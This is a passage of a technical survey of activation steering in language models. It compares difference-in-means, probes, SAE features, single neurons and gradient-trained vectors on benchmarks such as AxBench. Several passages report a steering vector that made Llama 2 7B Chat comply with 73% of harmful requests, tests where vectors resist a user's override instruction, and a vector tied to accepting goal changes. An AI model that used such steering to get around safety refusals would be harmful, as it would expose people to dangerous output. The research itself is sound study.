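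In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) instead project each group's average activation onto the concept's direction and steer only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5 7B, both projections are near zero in the early layers, clearly opposite in the middle layers, and less separated near the end. But the rule depends on where zero falls, so a layer with projections of −1 and 1 qualifies, while one with projections of 5 and 9 doesn't, even though its groups are farther apart.

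### What a fair comparison has to match

The best extraction method can depend on which token the activations come from. On the 512 concepts with hard labels, RFM performs best with the opening or closing marker, linear regression with "assistant", and logistic regression with the newline.

This may partly explain why RFM led on the 512 concepts but not on the 11 tasks in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. That study used the last token of each prompt for all three methods. In the 512-concept prompts, the last token is the newline, where logistic regression scores 41.5%, the average difference 40.0% and RFM 39.9%. The three methods ranked in the same order on the 11 tasks. The gaps are small enough for this to be a coincidence, but the study didn't test RFM on the 11 tasks with the tokens that suit it best.

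A comparison can be unfair even if every method uses the same layer. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method because the developers of three of these methods had trained and tested them at that layer, which may favour those three. Layer 20 is also about three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers but only about halfway through Gemma 2 9B's 42. A difference in results between the two models could therefore come from the layer's relative depth rather than the model's size.

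To find out which algorithm extracts the best vector from given activations, an experimenter should use the same tokens, labels and layers for every algorithm, and repeat the test with several choices of token. Someone choosing a method to use should instead tune these settings separately for each method, with equal effort. A study that tunes them for a new method but leaves the baseline at its defaults answers neither question, and its ranking is weak evidence about the extraction methods themselves.

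## Sparse autoencoder features and single neurons as steering vectors

The methods so far start with a concept and compute a vector for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, and the experimenter then looks for one that matches the concept. The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recounts that the model talked about the bridge when researchers increased the feature's activation.

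### Learning the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one value for each feature, and sets most of the values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its value on this token, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

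|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of non-zero values in z).

Using one more feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty λ. If λ is 0.5, a feature that cuts the error from 2.0 to 1.2 is worth using, but one that cuts it from 1.2 to 0.9 is not. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features. In the sparsest of the 131,000-feature dictionaries, only about ten features are non-zero on a typical token.

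A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it may not learn a feature for the concept the experimenter wants. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, expect minimising reconstruction error to favour common topics. They also explain that people steer with the decoder's directions because these describe how each feature contributes to the activation. The encoder's weights detect features, so they are open to the same objection as a probe's weights.

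Experimenters usually rely on automatic descriptions to find a feature. A language model reads the texts on which a feature has its highest values and summarises what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists these descriptions for Gemma Scope features, so an experimenter can search for "weddings" and steer with the features the search returns.

### Adding the direction or changing the value

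The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add its direction, h' = h + αdᵢ, exactly as with any other steering vector. The alternative is to encode the activation, change the feature's value, and decode the result. Jørgensen and Hansen set the value to a fixed number α, which researchers call clamping. They then add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, h − ĥ. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, leaving

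h' = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping is therefore also an addition along dᵢ, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose h = (3, 1), dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and the feature's value is 2. Clamping it to 5 adds 3dᵢ and gives (4.8, 3.4). If the value were already 5, clamping would add nothing, whereas activation addition would add the same vector in both cases.

Leaving out the reconstruction error changes the result. If the SAE reconstructs (3, 1) as (2.8, 1.1), the same clamp without the correction gives (4.6, 3.5). Even without steering, the model would run on slightly wrong activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a formula that omits the correction and sets the size of the push differently, by adding a multiple of the largest feature value found on the prompt.

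### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature that fires on a concept (has a value above zero there) does not necessarily make the model produce that concept. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires strongly on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues steered with it at medium strength, the model mentioned a teacher. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, steering with a layer 22 feature whose direction points towards "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

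Arad and colleagues measure this difference with two scores. For both, they first compare the feature's direction with the model's stored vector for each vocabulary token, as the model does with its internal state after the last block. The 20 best matches are the feature's top tokens.

- **Input score:** the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also among its top tokens.
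- **Output score:** the increase in the probability of a top token when the experimenter turns the feature up. The prompt is "In my experience," and the push is ten times the largest feature value on it.

The output score also includes a correction for the token's rank, (1 − rank/vocabulary size), but Gemma's vocabulary is so large that this is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. A score below 0.01 therefore means that even after a very large push, the most likely of the top tokens has less than about a 1% chance of coming next.

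In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. The features that scored high on both tended to produce words that go with the top token instead of the token itself. For example, turning up a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses.

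Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature and counted how often its 20 top tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. Without selection, the average count was 0.5 to 0.6. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same top tokens. The score suits concepts that have characteristic words, but it's less clear what it would measure for sycophancy.

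A feature's description may not reveal what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of dictionary related to the sparse autoencoder. Both features fired on "green" and pointed towards green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "Red" when it had to name the colour of grass, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

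To see whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. Its average score was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, when it saw the texts on which each feature fired most strongly. The score improved to 0.446 when it also saw the top output words, and to 0.355 when it also saw the later features that each one feeds into. These results are preliminary and the groups were chosen to be hard, but for features this similar, rankings based on the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing.

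Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good description of a feature isn't strong evidence that training found anything.

Choosing a single feature can also waste information, since an SAE may split one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best method. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper proposes including these similar features too.

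### Better selection on AxBench

In early 2025, AxBench reported that SAE features steered worse than even the average difference. Arad and colleagues argued that this was partly because of how the features were chosen, and tested their filter on the same benchmark with Gemma 2 9B. The table gives scores out of 2. The last four rows come from AxBench. ReFT-r1 is a one-direction intervention trained by gradient descent.

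| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Average difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the stricter filter, the SAE scores are about three times AxBench's, but the filter explains only part of the increase. The scores were already higher than AxBench's in the rerun without a filter, perhaps because Arad and colleagues drew different test instructions or because the grading is unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

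AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so when the filter discards a feature, it also removes that concept from the SAE's average. The averages for the other methods still include every concept. The filter also leaves no vector for someone who wants a discarded concept, whereas an average difference can be computed for any concept with examples. The results show that the output score can identify features worth using, but not that SAEs match trained methods on the full benchmark.

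### Choosing features with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen published a second rebuttal in May 2026. They discarded the automatic descriptions and labelled features from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They used 11 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each forum, they proceed as follows:

1. For every post, including its comments, find the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
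2. Treat each feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold. Try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the best.
3. Score how well each feature's predictions match each tag.
4. Discard tags with too few posts (50 was the threshold) and features with output scores below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

The matching score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + r × FP + FN),

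where TP is the number of posts the feature correctly matches to the tag, FP is the number it wrongly matches, and FN is the number it misses. The weight r is 1 in the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen use

r = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)),

where π is the share of posts with the tag. They set π₀ to 0.001, which makes false matches very expensive.

In the earlier recipe example, 90 of the 100 cheerful texts and 20 of the 100 neutral ones are recipes. A feature that fires on every recipe has an ordinary F1 of 180/(180 + 20 + 10), or 0.86, as a detector of cheerfulness. A cheerfulness feature that fires on 70 of the cheerful texts and none of the neutral ones has an F1 of 140/170, or 0.82, so ordinary F1 ranks the wrong feature higher. With π₀ = 0.001, r is 999, and the recipe feature's score falls below 0.01 while the cheerfulness feature's stays at 0.82. The choice of score may matter less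 in practice, since ordinary F1 also seemed to work once the minimum number of posts rose from 20 to 50.

Jørgensen and Hansen steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and had GPT-4o grade the replies by AxBench's rules. They tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums. For several forums, the selected features scored about as well as the LoRA reference, roughly 0.6 out of 2. Prompting still scored higher.

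The selected features came close to prompting on the concept rating, and most of the remaining gap comes from the ratings for fluency and following the instruction. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply received full marks for the concept and zero overall. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering controlled damage and consider it less useful in production than in research.

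The pipeline improves the choice of features as well as their names. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the old Neuronpedia descriptions for both groups, the features their pipeline had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones. Removing the output score made only a modest difference. This surprised them, because a feature that correlates with a topic doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it. Matching features to labels people assigned may already select many of the features that the output score would.

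Several differences from AxBench make the match with LoRA less impressive than it sounds:

- They chose the strength separately for each feature, from 20 values between 100 and 575, whereas AxBench used one value for all features. Cross-validation kept the test replies separate, but the extra tuning still helps.
- They tested only the concepts with the best-matching features. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than in AxBench, possibly because the tags are simpler than AxBench's descriptions.
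- They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its own set of SAEs.

However, the grading may understate the SAE results. A "cavalry" feature turned an example about a chicken into one about a horse, and a "spain" feature made the model write in Spanish, but both got zero for the concept.

### How much the labels replace

SAEs are attractive because they need no labelled examples, but Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline largely gives up this advantage. The dictionary comes from unlabelled text, and one dictionary serves every concept. But anyone with 50 tagged posts about baseball, plus posts about other things, can compute an average difference or train a probe. Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that SAE features can steer much better than AxBench suggested. However, they didn't test either alternative on the Stack Exchange posts, so their results don't show that SAE features steer better than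 those methods given the same labels.

It might, because the labels only choose among directions that are already fixed, so an uneven mix of topics can't blend into the vector as it does with an average. In the recipe example, selection returns either the recipe feature or the cheerfulness feature. The result is fairly clean if selection picks the right feature, but it may pick the wrong one, or the SAE may have no suitable feature.

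Arad and colleagues' output score keeps more of the original advantage because it needs no examples of the concept. But the score shows only that a feature affects the output, so the experimenter still needs descriptions or top tokens to identify the concept.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, points out that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than SAE directions while preserving quality. Hewitt also sees no reason to accept that SAE directions are more natural than vectors fitted to a task, as some people would argue. A network's neurons have a more obvious claim to be natural, since they are part of the model.

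### Neurons as ready-made vectors

A neuron here is one of the hidden units in a multilayer perceptron. Whenever it is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream:

contribution of neuron n = aₙwₙ,

where aₙ is a single number that depends on the context and wₙ is a column of the layer's output weights. This has the same form as zᵢdᵢ in an SAE, but ordinary training has already produced the vectors. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 of them.

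Researchers turned away from neurons largely because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, but an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

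Shone and Dunlap (2026) then used these vectors for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models using the passages on which they fired most strongly, automatically generated descriptions, and a readout of what each vector contributes to the output. The readout comes from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which averages matrices of derivatives over many token positions. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as the trained tools they were tested against. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than keyword and similarity search.

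If this holds up, it weakens the case for SAEs, because the neurons needed neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. Choosing a neuron still takes work, and its sign matters. The "John" neuron adds the name when its value is negative, so adding its vector with a positive coefficient would push away from "John". The readouts can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the J-lens, and developed a version that mostly discards them. A neuron also normally fires only on certain inputs, but a steering vector acts on all of them, so a neuron with a clear role in the network could still cause trouble when its vector is added constantly.

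Other evidence suggests that neurons have describable roles, though it doesn't test steering. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, and short descriptions of neurons distinguished passages that made them fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

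Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports a cruder experiment, which pushed every neuron in the model up and down, one at a time, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, at 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the activation itself, and the experiment used only one prompt. When 580 clear cases were rerun under three computing set-ups, 536 gave the same result.

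## Steering vectors trained by gradient descent

To train a steering vector by gradient descent, the experimenter chooses a target output, adds an initial vector to the model's activations, and adjusts the vector until that output becomes more probable. Average differences, linear probes and RFMs instead compute the vector from recorded activations, and the experimenter finds out only afterwards how adding it changes the text.

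The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Each training step has four parts:

1. Add the current vector to the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the remaining layers on a training example and compute the loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the wanted one.
3. Work backwards through those layers to find the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each number in the vector.
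4. Move the vector a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

These gradients come from the language model itself, unlike RFM's. In the terms of Belrose's argument, training is meant to find something like β, the direction in which the model's own score for the concept rises fastest. The resulting vector lacks the average difference's worst-case guarantee but may steer the model more effectively.

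### Learning from example answers

Wu and colleagues included the simplest version in AxBench as the supervised steering vector (SSV). Its loss is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; h + v),

where x is an instruction, y is an answer that contains the concept, and P is the probability that the steered model gives to each token of the answer. Fine-tuning uses the same loss but adjusts weights instead of one vector.

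SSV averaged 0.026 out of 2 on AxBench, far below the 0.239 of difference-in-means. The loss doesn't explain this low score, because Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained single vectors with the same loss and averaged 0.65 on the same sets of concepts. They searched 72 combinations of settings and multiplied the vector by a random coefficient between 2 and 20 at each training step. Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so without a multiplier the vector has to grow a lot to have much effect. Scores varied much more between tuning runs without the random coefficients.

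*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) goes further and trains the coefficient together with the vector, for interventions that change only the prompt's tokens.

### Detecting and producing the concept together

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one direction w of length 1 for both detection and steering. Each token gets a score aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If ā is the average of the k highest scores in the text, the training step adds āw to every activation, and the loss is

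L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; h + āw) + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k.

For example, if five tokens score 0, 4, 1, 6 and 0 and k is 2, then ā is 5, every activation moves by 5w, and the penalty is λ × 1. The penalty discourages w from responding to every token. If every score were zero, the activations would not move, so w can help to produce the example answers only if it responds to something in the examples. After training, the experimenter adds αw as with any other steering vector.

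ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 on AxBench, more than twice the score of difference-in-means. Among the methods tested that add a single vector, only ReFT-r1 performed nearly as well as fine-tuning.

### Preferring one answer to another

Both losses raise the probability of good answers without using bad ones. Preference training pairs each good answer with a bad one and widens the gap in probability between them.

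Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained steering vectors on preferences because of a problem with CAA. One of CAA's training questions asks whether to claim some buried gold in secret. When they appended the letter for claiming it and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, Llama 2 7B Chat still recommended honesty. Panickssery and colleagues had seen the model justify whichever letter they chose. It apparently doesn't do this when the chosen answer is unethical, and it didn't for any training example in the data on harmful requests, so in such cases the activation at the letter represents the behaviour poorly.

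Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), the method of Cao and colleagues, trains on whole answers. If r₊ shows the target behaviour and r₋ the opposite, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(dβ[log(P(r₊ | h + dv)/P(r₊ | h)) − log(P(r₋ | h + dv)/P(r₋ | h))]).

Here σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1, and d is randomly 1 or −1 at each step. Suppose d is 1 and the vector raises the log-probability of r₊ by 6 and lowers that of r₋ by 4. The bracket equals 10, the argument of σ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss is 0.31, compared with 0.69 without the vector. When d is −1, the same formula trains −v to favour r₋, so the finished vector can be added to steer towards r₊ or subtracted to steer towards r₋.

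On Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the BiPO vector for compliance made the model answer 73% of harmful requests, while adding CAA's vector left the figure at 0%. Subtracting the BiPO vector cut the success rate of one type of attack from 16% to 0%, while subtracting CAA's vector made no difference. Cao and colleagues got the compliant training answers from a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to comply, so BiPO could learn from text that the original model would hardly ever write.

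### RePS: preferences without a reference model

BiPO's loss measures every change relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this holds the vector back when the target is far from normal behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison. Let yᶜ be an answer with the concept, y an ordinary answer to the same instruction, and |y| the number of tokens in y. RePS computes

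Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ | x; h + fv) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x; h + fv),

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log P(y | x; h₀) − (1/|yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ | x; h₀),

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

The first line steers towards the concept with a random positive coefficient f. The second suppresses the concept by using h₀ = h − ReLU(h·v)v/|v|², which removes any positive component along v. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and the unsteered log-probability of y minus that of yᶜ. The weight β⁻ is the same with the answers swapped, and is usually 1.

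The weight β⁺ can be very large. If both answers have 50 tokens and their unsteered log-probabilities are −40 for y and −140 for yᶜ, then β⁺ is 100. Raising the average log-probability per token of yᶜ by 0.1 adds 10 to Δ⁺, while lowering that of y by 0.1 adds only 0.1. The first half of RePS therefore works almost like the language-modelling loss. This may be why Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the two losses produce vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept.

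RePS vectors averaged 0.72 on the four AxBench sets, three times the score of difference-in-means. Vectors trained with the language-modelling loss averaged 0.65. On the larger Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, RePS led by only 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers trained with one random seed, and when they repeated some tuning runs exactly, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. The results therefore support training over difference-in-means much more strongly than they support RePS over the simpler language-modelling loss.

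BiPO averaged 0.19 in these tests, below difference-in-means. The tests may understate how well it works, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 and trained on 72 pairs per concept, whereas Cao and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.0005 and several hundred pairs. BiPO can also steer larger models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to control how much the model seeks a relationship with the user, and found the middle layers most effective.

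Trained vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues suppressed 20 formatting styles, such as writing only in capitals, in Gemma 3 12B. The RePS vector scored 1.10 out of 2, against 0.77 for a system prompt. When the user's message told the model to ignore such instructions, the vector's score fell to 0.87 and the prompt's to 0.43. The prompt was better at suppressing ordinary concepts when the user didn't try to override it, scoring 1.30 against the vector's 1.04.

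### Editing a subspace

Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) trains an edit that depends on the activation:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are r perpendicular vectors of length 1. The edit replaces the activation's coordinates along these directions, Rh, with the target coordinates Wh + b, and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. If W equals R, the edit only adds the fixed vector Rᵀb.

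For example, let r = 1, R = (0.6, 0.8), W = 0 and b = 4.6. The activation (3, 1) has a coordinate of 2.6 along R, so the edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8). An activation whose coordinate is already 4.6 doesn't change, just as clamping an SAE feature to its current value has no effect.

LoReFT averaged 0.741 in AxBench, where it edited four layers. *On representation steering* notes that LoReFT adds essentially no computation to generating each new token, because it normally edits only the prompt's tokens. But its extra flexibility makes it harder to train. With the RePS loss, LoReFT scored 0.65 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.44 on the 27B model, while single vectors scored 1.23 and 1.27. Wu, Yu and colleagues decided that finding good settings for the largest model would take too many runs, so these scores reflect the difficulty of tuning LoReFT more than its potential.

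The location of the edit also affects how well it works. Adila and Cooper explain in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that ReFT usually changes a multilayer perceptron's output before the network adds it to the residual stream, so ReFT can't change what the stream already contains. They estimate that such an edit can reach at most about 70% of what fine-tuning changes in a block's output, and only 40% in some layers. In models with one billion parameters, editing after the addition gave better results than ReFT with a similar number of trained values.

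### Learning from rewards

Sometimes the experimenter can score behaviour but has no example answers. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, compute a vector from scored attempts:

v = average of (Gₜ − b)∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the network chooses action aₜ when it observes oₜ, Gₜ is the reward it collects from then on, and b is a typical reward. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The formula adds this direction when Gₜ is above b and subtracts it when Gₜ is below b. It also corrects for attempts that came from a different network. The vector comes from a single gradient calculation rather than repeated updates.

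They tested the method on small networks that play games. In the simplest game, the network can reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. Without steering, it took the upper route 43% of the time. Policy gradient steering raised this to 82%, close to the 86% achieved by fine-tuning. With CAA, it was 41%.

CAA failed because the network receives the same input at the decision point whichever route it then takes, so the difference in activations is h − h = 0. The activations differ only after the routes separate, and those differences reflect where the player is, which doesn't affect the earlier decision. K-Steer, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, also failed, at 45%. RFM would probably fail here too, since it would learn from the same activations and labels.

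A language model's activations contain more information about what it is about to write, and CAA often works in language models. But CAA uses the activation at the answer letter, after the choice, which may partly explain the failures that Cao and colleagues found.

### The price of training

Training needs a small set of complete answers. AxBench supplies 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and Wu and colleagues put the cost at under $0.00006 per example. RePS uses 72 pairs and trains a vector in five to eight minutes. BiPO trained on 307 to 700 examples for most behaviours, with up to 20 passes through them, on one A100.

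Tuning takes longer than the final training run. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 72 trials for each combination of loss and intervention on the smaller models, with three concepts per trial. At five to eight minutes per concept, that comes to 18 to 29 hours of training for each combination, not counting the time to generate and grade replies. A poor choice of learning rate or number of passes could explain why SSV did so badly.

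The other danger is overfitting. A vector with thousands of parameters can fit quirks of its 72 training answers, especially when one language model wrote them all. AxBench drew its training instructions for mathematical concepts from mathematics problems but tested the vectors on general requests. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect this mismatch is why scores differed markedly between mathematics, code and ordinary text. For Gemma 3 they replaced the specialised instructions with general ones. They also found that leaving the end-of-text marker out of the training answers raised scores, perhaps only because the grader gives longer replies higher scores.

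### Generating a vector from a description

All these methods must be trained again for each new concept, so 500 concepts at five to eight minutes each would take 42 to 67 hours. HyperSteer and FLAS avoid this by training a second network that takes a written description of the concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", and produces the intervention. During training, the gradient passes through the frozen language model and the intervention into the second network's weights. Afterwards, a new concept needs no examples or training of its own.

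This approach moves the training to the beginning, when the second network has to learn from many concepts. The data can be cheap, since at AxBench's price 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. The second network also takes up memory, has to fit the activations of a particular model, and may do badly on descriptions unlike those in its training data. Prompting is the obvious alternative, since anyone who can describe a concept to the second network can put the same description in a prompt.

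### One vector, four tasks

A trained vector may not represent cheerfulness even if it reliably produces cheerful text. Two experiments that Hewitt published in November 2026 support this. They challenge two ideas about concepts as directions: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector v to steer a model toward four different behaviours, one of which was writing text with negative sentiment. Scaling v by a different coefficient (α₁, α₂, α₃ or α₄) produced each behaviour without the other three. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for a different task. Their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

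A toy network shows how this is possible. Suppose later layers respond to a push of size α with

ReLU(α − 1) − 2ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3).

This equals 1 when α is 2, and 0 when α is 1, 3 or 4. Similar units centred on 5 could trigger another behaviour when α is 5. For sums of vectors, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose three behaviours depend on ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Then v₁ triggers only the first, v₂ only the second, and v₁ + v₂ only the third. A real model has far more such units for an optimiser to use.

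Good steering at one coefficient is therefore not enough to show that a vector represents a concept. The same direction might have a different effect when the coefficient is doubled, so a user who increases the coefficient needs to test the new value.

Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often it happens by accident. Ordinary trained vectors can work well when added together. When Cao and colleagues added their vectors for hallucination and for accepting changes to the model's goals, both behaviours became stronger than with either vector alone. Hallucination rose from 2.64 to 3.24 on a four-point scale. Poupart and colleagues trained separate vectors for three chess tactics, and adding all three improved the network's moves on each tactic more than adding only that tactic's vector did.

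Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may really be linear, but questions relying on linearity without testing it. As with SAE directions, Hewitt rejects the argument that average differences are more natural than trained vectors and so less likely to behave like this. Averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too, and Hewitt challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. That is a fair demand, but nobody has to accept that average differences share the problem until someone finds it in them.

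Another reason not to read a vector as a concept is that it may not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for an experimenter with access to one layer, infinitely many directions can have identical observable effects. In the simplest case, the later layers ignore some direction u, so v and v + u steer identically. A vector trained from zero, as in BiPO, wouldn't pick up u because the gradient along u is zero, but an average difference between activations could contain a lot of u.

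In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared vectors from four steering methods with SAE features for 950 concepts. Shukla broke each vector down into SAE features. If the vector encoded its concept, the matching feature should have been prominent, but it was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The mismatch could be due to the features as much as the vectors, since feature descriptions are often wrong. But a vector can change behaviour reliably even if neither its intended concept nor its SAE features correctly describe what it represents.

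## Setting the size and form of the push

A steering vector supplies only a direction. The experimenter must decide how far to push along it and whether to push every activation by the same amount, and these decisions can matter more than the choice of vector. On the 11 tasks in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, vectors found with RFM, logistic regression and the average difference had average scores within two points of one another. Changing how the strength was set raised all three averages by 8 to 13 points.

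### Tuning a fixed coefficient

Grid search is a slow way to tune a fixed coefficient because the model must generate a new set of replies to grade for each value on a list. On the 11 tasks, one search took 65 minutes on average for Llama 3.1 8B and almost three hours for the 70B model.

Searching for a separate coefficient at each layer would take far longer, because ten candidate values at each of 32 layers give 10³² combinations. Experimenters therefore tend to use the same coefficient at every layer, even if some layers need a larger push.

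The search is much faster with multiple-choice questions, because the experimenter can read the model's answer probabilities without generating text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tuned average-difference vectors for seven behaviours in this way. Raj first added and subtracted each vector at each layer, with a coefficient of 1, to find the layer where this changed the answers most. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around it, kept the layer with the largest effects, and finally chose a coefficient under a limit on the damage to other abilities. However, a coefficient tuned on answer letters may not suit free text, where CAA's effects were less consistent.

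### Comparing pushes across layers and models

Even if every steering vector has length 1, the same coefficient can mean a large push in one study and a small one in another, because activations differ in length. In Qwen2.5 7B, Dang and Ngo found that activation length grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle, and grows sharply again near the output. Models differ as well. In one experiment with vectors of length 1, the CLAS researchers searched coefficients from −4 to 4 on Qwen2.5 7B but only from −1 to 1 on the Llama models.

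Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation:

η = |α|m/r.

Here m is the length of the steering vector before the coefficient multiplies it, and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Raj first rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length at each layer, so that a given α produces a push of the same length for every behaviour.

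Suppose the steering vector has length 4 at an early layer, where activations have an average length of 20. A coefficient of 2 gives η = 2 × 4/20 = 0.4. At a late layer, the vector has length 6 and the activations have an average length of 120, so the same coefficient gives η = 2 × 6/120 = 0.1. An equally strong relative push there would require a coefficient of 8.

This scale makes results from different studies easier to compare. Xenos and colleagues' projected vectors nearly always worked best at 0.3 of the activation's length or more, while the experiment that pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B used 0.5 to 1.25. But η measures only the size of a push, one layer at a time. Two pushes with the same η can have very different effects if their directions differ.

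### Rotations and affine maps

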